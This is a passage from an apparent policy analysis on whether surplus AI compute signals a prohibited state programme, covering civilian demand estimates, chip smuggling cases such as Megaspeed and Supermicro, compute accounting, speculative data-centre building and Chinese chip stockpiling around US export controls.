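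Step 4 is also the most important step for the argument from surplus. It assumes that four fifths of the chips are idle for ordinary reasons, such as waiting for installation or being held in reserve. An analyst who wants to know whether China's spare capacity is suspicious can't start from that assumption. But treating 558,000 as China's entire need would make 80% of its compute look surplus, and much of that could be chips that haven't been installed yet.

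Civilian demand for AI compute is harder to estimate than demand for reactor fuel, because physics determines how much fuel a reactor burns, but no constant relates the number of users to the number of chips they need. Corvino estimates that 300 million casual users in China, each generating about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. At the rate Corvino uses for American businesses, 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, the same use would need more than 15,000. Casual users may get answers from smaller models, but an outsider would have to know which ones to estimate their demand. A company that generated a trillion tokens a year would match the output of 2.7 million of these users.

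Research demand for compute has no natural limit. A reactor with a full core needs no more fuel for the time being, but a laboratory that gets twice as many chips can usually find twice as many experiments to run. Future demand is even harder to estimate. Corvino's method implies that China would need a stock of about 5 million, 11 million or 22 million H100e, depending on whether serving grows twofold, fivefold or tenfold during 2026. A government that planned for tenfold growth would appear to have built about four times as much as it needed if serving only doubled.

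Compute can also serve customers abroad without the chips crossing a border. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on chips in Southeast Asia. American law allows such rentals. The chips in Tencent's deal would count towards Japan's stock if they were in Japan, even though the demand for them came from China. Company records do not solve this problem, because most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*).

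Nor can an analyst start from a country's own figure, because no state declares how much compute it expects to need.

### Gulf campuses and country caps

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, 5 gigawatts would run about 2.4 million H100e, more than four times Corvino's minimum for all of China's workloads. The Emirates have about 11 million people, so nearly the whole campus would be surplus to their own demand.

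The planners meant the campus to serve American cloud companies and their customers across a region much larger than the UAE, so contracts are a better measure of its declared civilian need than the Emirati population. If foreign companies reserved four fifths of the capacity, the remaining fifth, about 480,000 H100e, would still be a lot for a country of that size, and an analyst could reasonably ask who will use it. It might be for future customers, because companies often build data centres before they have tenants. Even for the reserved chips, contracts show who the customers are but not what they will run.

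The United States had tried a different approach that January, when the Biden administration capped chip imports for most countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts each country's limit at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. The limit could as much as double for a country that aligned its chip controls with American ones. Less powerful chips such as the H20 did not count toward the cap, and countries could get around it by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted.

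The United States set the same cap on chip exports to Switzerland, with 9 million people, as to India, with 1.4 billion, so the cap was not an estimate of any country's need. It was a fixed ceiling, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1-tonne limit, but states accepted that limit by treaty, while the chip caps were an American export rule. A country that exceeded its cap by buying chips elsewhere would have broken no promise, and the excess would have been weak evidence of what it intended.

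At Horinger's ratio, 50,000 H100e would use about 2% of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. The Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule two days before companies had to comply, in the same week that it announced the campus.

### Megaspeed's missing processors

No government is publicly known to have accused another of a forbidden AI project because the other had too many chips. Investigators have, however, used a mismatch between capacity and declared need as evidence against companies. The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath Online. The processors were worth at least $4.6 billion, and more than half were Blackwell chips,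 which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

Nvidia's inspections found equipment containing about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, according to the Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. That left 50,000 unaccounted for, or 37% of the imports. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that American officials had also noticed that the volume of imports did not match the capacity of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed.

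The comparison resembles the material balance for Iraq's growth medium, which showed that 44% was missing. But a gap at a cloud company has more possible innocent explanations than the one at Iraq's hospitals did. The company might have processors in warehouses, in transit or at sites the inspectors did not visit, or some might have arrived after the inspection. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at least 17,544 processors arrived in Malaysia in November 2025. If the inspectors had finished before then, these would explain about a third of the gap. They would also raise the question of how Megaspeed got them, because Nvidia says it had banned all sales to the company five months earlier.

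Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its checks had found everything in the right place. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but gave no number. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this.

Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had given American officials a count of the processors Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's partners that was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia checked the sites against that count, it would have expected to find about 86,000 processors and concluded that nothing was missing. A balance is reliable only if its record of what went in is accurate, which is why customs data from two countries were so useful here.

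Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes its statement that inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations". The Malaysian ministry disputes this, saying in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) that its visits were routine monitoring and that it was checking whether Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate had re-exported any chips. Constantin (2026) reported in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* that Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed and six people.

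The US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) confirmed on 16 November that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation, but referred only to conduct that "may have occurred". Nvidia was still calling the diversion claims "debunked" that month. By early December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. He said Nvidia had not known. A Senate committee then questioned him about Megaspeed and smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Commerce Department has since blacklisted Megaspeed. Mollman (2026), in *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*, reports that senators want the commerce secretary to explain on 17 December why the blacklisting took so long.

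### A buyer with nowhere to put its servers

Supermicro, an American company, builds servers around Nvidia chips. By April 2026 the Justice Department had indicted several Supermicro employees, and the authorities had arrested an executive. Prosecutors accuse the employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

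The prosecutors argue partly that the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use the massive quantities" it ordered. The first premise of the argument from surplus is better supported here, because servers, unlike chatbot users, have fairly fixed physical needs. A typical eight-chip Nvidia server of this period draws 10 to 14 kilowatts, so running all 80,000 chips at once would take at least 100 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whether a company has access to that much power and space is a question of fact. An honest reseller also buys more servers than it can use, but it should be able to name the customers who received them.

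The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The charges remain allegations. In their November statement on Megaspeed, the Departments of Commerce and Justice said that seventeen people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations had been charged under the Trump administration.

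In both cases the mismatch is evidence that chips were diverted, but not that they were used for weapons. The missing chips could be used for customer service, video recommendations or missile guidance. A broker described arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, so at least one alleged buyer was commercial. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers who pay that much are probably short of compute, so smuggling is better evidence of unmet demand than of a national surplus.

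C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The evidence of possible military use came from who the buyers were, and 56 chips would be too few to notice in any estimate of China's total compute.

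### Compute accounting

Some proposals for international agreements on AI include *compute accounting*. Each country would declare its chips and how it had used them, and inspectors would check whether the declared workloads accounted for all the available computing time. Chips last for years and are not used up as Iraq's growth medium was, but the computing time they provide is limited. In a year, 100,000 H100e provide 876 million H100e-hours, and a country cannot save unused hours for later.

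An invented declaration for those chips might look like this:

| Use | H100e-hours (millions) |
|---|---:|
| Serving | 430 |
| Training | 200 |
| Research | 90 |
| Idle, under repair or awaiting installation | 120 |
| Unexplained | 36 |
| Total | 876 |

Only 4% is unexplained, but those hours would be enough for about a dozen training runs the size of the one for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 in 2024, on H800s that each count as one H100e. A state could also hide work by declaring the chips idle, so inspectors would need electricity records to check whether they were switched off.

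For the accounts to work, a country would have to declare the model, serial number, owner and location of every large stock of chips, and report each sale, move and disposal. Data centres would have to report how many hours went to training, serving and research, and keep logs that inspectors could sample. The layout of a cluster might also help inspectors check these reports.

Cloud companies would also need to report who rented their chips, so that a Chinese company's computing in Malaysia was counted exactly once. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

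Inspectors could account for every hour of use on declared chips and still miss every undeclared chip. Epoch AI's interval for chips smuggled into China is alone 1.3 million H100e wide, more than twice Corvino's minimum for the country's entire civilian workload. A register that tracked chips from the factory would cover new chips much better than old ones. According to Epoch AI, the compute in each quarter's chip sales has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, chips made before the register began would soon make up a small share of total compute.

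## Speculative building of AI data centres

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI data centres. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) quotes an estimate that the whole generative AI market earns nearly $200 billion a year. The companies are building for customers they hope to have later. If commercial builders often end up with more compute than they can sell, a surplus will be common in peaceful states, and the third premise will fail for AI.

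### Why builders overshoot

Companies have to commit to compute long before they know how much they will need. At the end of September 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. OpenAI's commitments equal 15 years of revenue at the rate it was earning in November.

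A shortage of compute may also cost a company more than a surplus. Idle chips lose money, but a company that runs out may lose its customers to a rival for good. Amazon described its expansion to investors as "a once in a lifetime opportunity". A textbook rule called the newsvendor model gives the most profitable amount to build:

chance that capacity covers demand = cost of shortage ÷ (cost of shortage + cost of idleness)

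If each missing chip costs a company three times as much as each idle one, the company should build enough to cover demand in 75% of cases. If it thinks demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100,000 and 500,000 H100e, it should build 400,000, although average demand is only 300,000. Half the time, at least a quarter of its chips will be idle, even though it made no mistake. Competition adds to the excess. Three companies that each expect to win half of the same market will together build for 150% of it.

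Suppliers can increase orders further by financing their customers. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed their data-centre loans. Customers can then order more chips than their revenue alone would support, so orders become a poorer guide to demand.

Forecasts of demand have been wrong in both directions. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, growing even faster than in 2025. But *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue then stalled at about $50 billion, roughly 20% below what the company expected. Efficiency is just as hard to predict. Meta expects to cut the cost of running its AI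 system Muse more than tenfold within a year, which could mean it needs only a tenth of the chips for the same amount of use.

### Spending, revenue and the fall in AI shares

The four companies' capital spending is almost four times the industry's yearly revenue, but this comparison exaggerates the surplus because the equipment will earn money for years. It is fairer to compare revenue with depreciation, the part of the equipment's cost that companies charge to each period. *New data suggests AI investments are starting to pay off* reports an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that AI revenue outside China was $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while depreciation was $21 billion.

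Depreciation will rise as new equipment comes into use. Google spends about 65% of its infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centres. If the four companies spent their whole 2026 budget on AI in those proportions, and the buildings lasted 20 years, depreciation would rise by about $23 billion a quarter. Revenue would have to roughly double to keep up, and by August it had nearly doubled.

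Analysts also disagree about what counts as AI revenue. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares 2025 estimates ranging from $37 billion, for American companies' spending on generative AI, to $1.478 trillion, for all AI spending worldwide. An analyst could use the first figure to argue that the industry has built far too much and the second to argue that it has not.

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. On 8 October, AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower than believed*). On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it 11.9% below its October record. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, reported a further fall of 5.3% on 20 November, which wiped out the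 year's gains. On 4 December, Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, fell 12% on news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

Investors gave several reasons for selling AI stocks. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) mentions the rising cost of borrowing, fears of a bubble, and Democratic victories in the midterm elections, which made government pauses in data-centre construction more likely. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) adds doubts about the return on AI spending. Only the fears of a bubble and the doubts about returns suggest that companies may be building too much. A pause in construction would instead make compute scarcer.

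The possible pauses are also a reason not to count announced projects as capacity. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. If none of that 30% opened on time, counting all the expected capacity would overestimate the year's additions by more than 40%.

Even if AI is as useful as its builders expect, they may have built too much too soon. Croucher quotes a warning from the European Central Bank that a debt-fuelled boom could end in overbuilding and losses for creditors. Telecoms companies overbuilt in the late 1990s and many went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up with their networks. Until then, an outsider comparing capacity with current use would have found a large surplus with a purely commercial cause.

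### China's underused computing centres

By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, found that in 2025 users took up 1.4 billion of about 3.8 billion available chip-hours, or 36.8%. A research institute at the server maker Inspur put average utilisation at about 30%.

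Local governments caused much of the speculative building. They measure success by the money invested, the number of server racks and the theoretical processing power, none of which depends on having customers. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties competing for data centres, and one county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reports that construction grants and vouchers for buying compute also attracted investors who knew little about the industry. One new hall in western China had space for 100,000 Chinese-made chips, but less than 20% of that space was in use.

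Beijing has tried to curb speculative building. The national planning agency has tightened its rules on new large computing centres and wants underused ones consolidated. A national computing network now connects about 70% of the country's AI compute, which should help distant customers find idle chips. These measures are consistent with a government worried about waste, though a connected network would also be easier for the state to commandeer.

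In early 2026 Shi Ke, a member of China's national political advisory body, publicly warned that computing centres could become the digital equivalent of abandoned building sites. As with Europe's protein factories, public arguments about wasted money are evidence that a surplus is innocent.

### Why utilisation rates vary

A data centre's utilisation rate can describe the building, the chips or the business. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists five measures the industry uses. The figures here are for an invented data centre.

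| Measure | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Rack-up rate | Places that contain equipment | 50% |
| Power-on rate | Installed chips that are running | 80% |
| Chip utilisation | How heavily the running chips are loaded | 50% |
| Effective training utilisation | Computing that advances the training, after waits and failures | 60% |
| Commercial utilisation | Installed capacity that customers pay for | 30% |

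The owner could advertise a rate of 80%, while a critic could multiply the first four figures and say the centre does only 12% of the useful work it would do if it were full and ran perfectly.

A Tencent Cloud executive, Zhang Jin, also arrived at 30% for China's AI centres, but calculated it differently. Zhang multiplied an average efficiency of 0.6 (how fast the chips run) by an average load of 0.5 (how fully users occupy them). On these figures, half the capacity is idle and the other half runs at 60% of its rated speed. Some Chinese commentators nevertheless take the 30% to mean that 70% of China's compute is idle.

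CAICT's figure also seems to leave out many chips. Its 3.8 billion available hours equal the output of only about 434,000 chips running all year, but Chinese buyers had legally acquired nearly two million foreign chips. The figure probably excludes much of what the big technology companies run for themselves, which would help explain how Alibaba's chief executive could tell investors that almost no chip in the company's cloud servers was idle.

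A JPMorgan report mentions estimates that up to 80% of Chinese data centres may be idle. This is the most dramatic figure, but it is even less useful. Huxiu objects that it mixes AI centres with ordinary data centres, which host websites and company software.

### Shortage and surplus together

There is also good evidence that compute is scarce. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside firms delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than fourfold. This is only partial evidence of scarcity, because most compute belongs to or serves other organisations.

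Access is also tight in China. The leading computing platforms run at 90–95% of capacity and have orders booked until 2028, so new customers may have to wait. Chinese factories can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) forecasts that Chinese cloud companies will double the data-centre capacity they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. Companies that sell compute benefit from describing it as scarce, but paying for capacity abroad is stronger evidence of scarcity than their claims are.

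Data centres can sit idle during a compute shortage because customers cannot easily replace one kind of compute with another. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, on three kinds of mismatch. Training models needs large clusters, while serving them needs small ones. Capacity is short at busy hours and idle at others. Places with cheap electricity often lack customers, while places with customers lack power.

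Many local centres are also harder to use because they installed Chinese chips, and developers used to Nvidia's programming tools find it expensive to switch. In 2023 and 2024, local governments planned many centres for training models, but most companies turned out to want to adapt or run existing models. An analyst who adds up the country's chips will therefore find a surplus, even if companies cannot rent a large, reliable cluster.

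### The effect on the likelihood ratio

Nobody has measured how often peaceful states have surplus compute. The earlier example assumed that 80% of states with a prohibited programme had a surplus, compared with 20% of peaceful ones. Commercial overbuilding could make the second figure much higher. Here is what happens to 100 states, ten of which have a programme:

| Peaceful states with a surplus | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a programme, given a surplus | False positives |
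|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 4.0 | 31% | 18 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 18% | 36 |
| 60% | 1.3 | 13% | 54 |
| 70% | 1.1 | 11% | 63 |

If 70% of states without a weapons programme have a surplus, finding one barely changes the initial 10% probability of a programme. The 80% figure for states with a programme may be too low, because a state with a secret programme can also have an overbuilt commercial industry. But even if every state with a programme had a surplus, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.4 (100 divided by 70), and the probability would be 14%.

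The 70% figure is most plausible for countries with a large AI industry, such as the United States and China. A country with few AI companies and no foreign tenants has less opportunity to overbuild commercially. If only 20% of such countries had a surplus for innocent reasons, the original ratio of 4 would still apply to them.

Some analysts have already treated China's fast building as a sign of strategic intent. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence firm Strider and the American non-profit SCSP, counted more than 750 exaflops of AI capacity, announced or in operation, against a Chinese government target of 105 for 2025. (An exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second.) The report called the programme state-driven and "not a market trend". But an official target is not an estimate of civilian need, and nearly half of the 207 centres in the report had only been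 announced. Local governments trying to raise their investment figures could also have produced the excess without any military plan.

Strider and SCSP also found that 88 of the 856 organisations involved in the centres, about 10%, had ties to China's armed forces, its defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. They give no comparable figure for Chinese technology and construction companies generally, so it is unclear whether 10% is high.

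### What would make a surplus more suspicious

State funding without customers is common among China's local computing centres, so it is weaker evidence of weapons intent there than it would be in a country where private companies pay for most data centres. It would also be stronger evidence if the money came from a defence ministry instead of a county hoping to attract business.

Secrecy about tenants is also weak evidence by itself. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity and rents nearly all of that space, but it is unlisted and publishes no full accounts. Several of the largest landlords are also unlisted. A refusal to name a tenant would be stronger evidence if the inspector had promised confidentiality, because commercial secrecy would no longer explain it.

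A data centre without known customers is more suspicious if it is busy, because failed commercial projects tend to stand idle, while a prohibited project would use its chips. Their electricity use would be hard to hide from anyone with access to the centre's meter readings. A state could keep chips idle for later use, but newer chips soon make them outdated, so a reserve of chips loses value faster than a reserve of fermenters.

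A state would also look suspicious if it kept its best chips away from companies that were paying extra for such chips or renting them abroad. Suppose, with invented figures, that among states with a surplus, half of those with a prohibited programme do this, but only 10% of peaceful ones do. The likelihood ratio for this sign is then 5. Combined with the ratio of 1.1 for the surplus itself, it would raise the probability of a programme from 10% to about 39%, and nearly all of the increase would come from the withheld chips.

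Commercial builders should respond when money becomes harder to raise, so the autumn of 2026 offers another test of a builder's motives. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" in supporting its customers' projects, and Reuters relayed a report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some outside data centres. If a builder with no customers carried on at full speed, it would need another source of money and another reason to build.

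## China's chip stockpiling before export controls

A company may also buy more chips than it can use because it expects to lose access to them. Chinese companies imported nearly $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States restricted it, according to Epoch AI. Those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 Nvidia H100s, roughly 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The expected ban is an obvious civilian motive for buying early, but a government preparing for war would also want chips before an enemy could cut off the supply.

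### Controls and purchases, 2022 to 2026

Nvidia responded to the first rounds of American controls by designing slower chips that it could still sell to China. Chinese companies bought these in large numbers until the next round.

| Date | Change in the rules | Chinese purchases and orders |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines | About 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, Nvidia's slower replacements |
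| October 2023 | US restricts the replacements | About 1 million H20s in 2024 ($12 billion) |
| December 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines | 7 million memory chips in the month before (over $1 billion) |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | At least $16 billion of H20 orders from January to March |
| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction, then China limits imports | H20 sales do not resume |
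| January 2026 | US starts to consider licences for the faster H200 | No H200 revenue for Nvidia by May |
| July–August 2026 | China allows limited H200 imports | 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent |
| October 2026 | None | Over 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards ordered (over $35 billion) |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote use of advanced chips | About 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong |

The A800 and H800 figures come from Zakaria's count of legal imports, and the 2024 figure for H20 shipments is an analysts' estimate given in Fortune (2025). Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, reported the orders that followed in early 2025. These $16 billion of orders were worth more than the previous year's shipments, but most of the chips never arrived. If imports up to April 2025 totalled nearly $18 billion and $12 billion of that came in 2024, only about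 $6 billion worth can have arrived in 2025. Counting orders would have made the new stockpile look more than twice as large as it was.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that HBM accounts for about half the cost of making an AI chip, and also reports the purchase of 7 million Samsung memory chips. Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more HBM since early 2024, and The Jakarta Post (2024) reported that China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. The buyers had plenty of warning, because the press reported the likely controls six months before they took effect (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025, *Silent Saboteurs*).

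Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight of these memory chips, so 7 million would be enough for about 875,000 processors. That is slightly more than the highest estimate of Huawei's production in 2025, although other companies bought some of the memory. Goujon and colleagues thought the stock would help Huawei meet its production targets that year but would not last.

Chinese companies also bought more chipmaking machines. The industry association SEMI put China's spending on them at about $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, though much of this equipment was for making older kinds of chip. In October 2022 the United States made American toolmakers withdraw their service engineers from China's advanced production lines. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted spare parts and upgrades, but as of February 2025 they still let their companies service machines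 already in China, which makes a stockpile of machines much more useful.

### The case for preparation for war

In a 2024 article for *War on the Rocks*, Mike Studeman, a former commander of the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argued that China was preparing for a conflict over Taiwan. Analysts who share this concern often point to China's reserves of grain, oil and metals. The US government estimates that China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks and two thirds of its maize stocks. On this reasoning, a government preparing to manage without imported food and fuel would also want a reserve of chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would interrupt the supply regardless of export controls.

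China's armed forces also have uses for AI chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes China's need for them as commercial, medical and military. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American export restrictions, named a supplier for two H200s, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*. But purchases this small look like a laboratory buying for its own work, and little can be inferred from them about why companies imported hundreds of thousands of H20s.

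The comparison with commodities is weakest on who did the buying. A state agency manages China's strategic reserves of grain, oil and metals, whereas internet companies ordered most of the H20s for their own use. The government could commandeer the chips in a war, as it could lorries or ships, but that possibility does not show why the buyers ordered them.

### The case for ordinary hoarding

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for possible US restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. They asked Nvidia for about a million of the chips, ideally by the end of May 2025. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company said that every major company in the industry had been stockpiling. The executive saw no reason not to, since the chip was still legal and performed well.

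A million chips was about a year's supply for the three companies. A business could easily justify that much if it expected to lose its main supplier. Iraq's 195-year supply of growth medium was much harder to explain.

The companies also had immediate commercial uses for the chips. In February 2025 Tencent started adding DeepSeek's AI model to WeChat, its messaging and payments app, which greatly increased Tencent's need for computing power. Smaller companies in healthcare and education were also buying servers to run DeepSeek's models. The H20 is well suited to running trained models, so much of the apparent stockpile may have gone straight into use.

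### A test of timing

The timing of purchases can help distinguish corporate hoarding from a state reserve. A company that fears a ban buys early, then buys more slowly if the ban is lifted, because it can then buy chips as it needs them. A government building a wartime reserve should keep buying even when a ban is unlikely, and should care less about price.

Chinese chip purchases rose when companies expected controls. In August 2023, two months before the United States restricted the A800 and H800, the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. The memory purchases of late 2024 and the H20 orders of early 2025 followed the same pattern.

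A rush to buy chips before export controls is only weak evidence of hoarding, because companies would hurry to buy before a ban whether or not their government wanted a reserve. If companies rush to buy in 90% of states with no plans for war and 95% of states that have them, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. Seeing a rush would then raise a 10% probability of war preparations to 10.5%.

Buying after a ban is lifted is a better test. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall at first when the United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. One would expect this if companies wanted chips to use and thought they could soon buy them legally again. But the Chinese government intervened, so nobody learned how many H20s they would have bought.

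### China's limits on the H20 and H200

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The government was also reluctant about the H200, a much faster chip that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China. The government worried that large imports of American processors would hold back China's own chip industry and might pose a cybersecurity risk, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

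The government relented slightly in July 2026. It told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed, why they needed them, and why a Chinese chip would not do (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). These applications are the closest thing China has to a declaration of civilian need for compute, but they are private and cover only one kind of chip. The total under discussion was fewer than 200,000 chips, under half of what the companies had asked for (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). In August, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that the first chips had arrived.

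Far more H200s were piling up just outside the mainland, in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who estimated about 600,000. An H200 does about as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so this would be about 600,000 H100e, more than all the legally imported chips in Zakaria's table. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. If both accounts are right, nearly all of the 600,000 arrived within four months.

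An outsider who counted these chips as Chinese capacity would find an enormous idle surplus, but its immediate cause is a lack of import permits. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland, so some of the chips may not be meant for use there.

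These limits are good evidence against a state reserve of imported chips. A government that wanted one would probably have let companies buy as many H20s and H200s as they could while the United States allowed it. Suppose that only 10% of governments building such a reserve would limit purchases, but 40% of other governments in China's position would do so to protect their own chipmakers. The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, which lowers a 10% probability of a reserve to about 3%.

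The limits are much weaker evidence against preparation for war in general. A government that expected a long conflict might decide that domestic factories were worth more than a stockpile of foreign chips, and might accept a shortage now to build them. It would also be wary of relying on American hardware in a war with the United States. Protecting the domestic industry makes commercial sense too, so the policy does little to show whether a government fears war or sanctions.

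In a crisis, however, the Chinese government could presumably move the chips in Hong Kong to the mainland quickly, since Hong Kong is part of China. The government may therefore have a reserve within reach without having planned one. But if it had wanted to keep those chips in Hong Kong as a reserve, it would have had little reason to leave China's largest AI companies short of them.

The companies behave as if they are short of chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, as BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports. Nvidia designed this card for powerful desktop computers, not large data centres, but it complies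 with the export rules.

These orders are probably larger than the companies need. Nvidia told its partners that they might get only 5–10% of the cards they requested, and a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to request ten times what it needs. At those rates, the three companies would receive roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

Another test of the Chinese government's motives may come soon. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Companies that fear a ban will probably now press harder for permission to import the H200s in Hong Kong. If the government still refuses, protecting Chinese chipmakers will look like the better explanation for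 its refusal. If it suddenly admits all 600,000, its motive will be harder to interpret, because it could want a reserve or have given in to the companies.

### Why chips make a poor reserve

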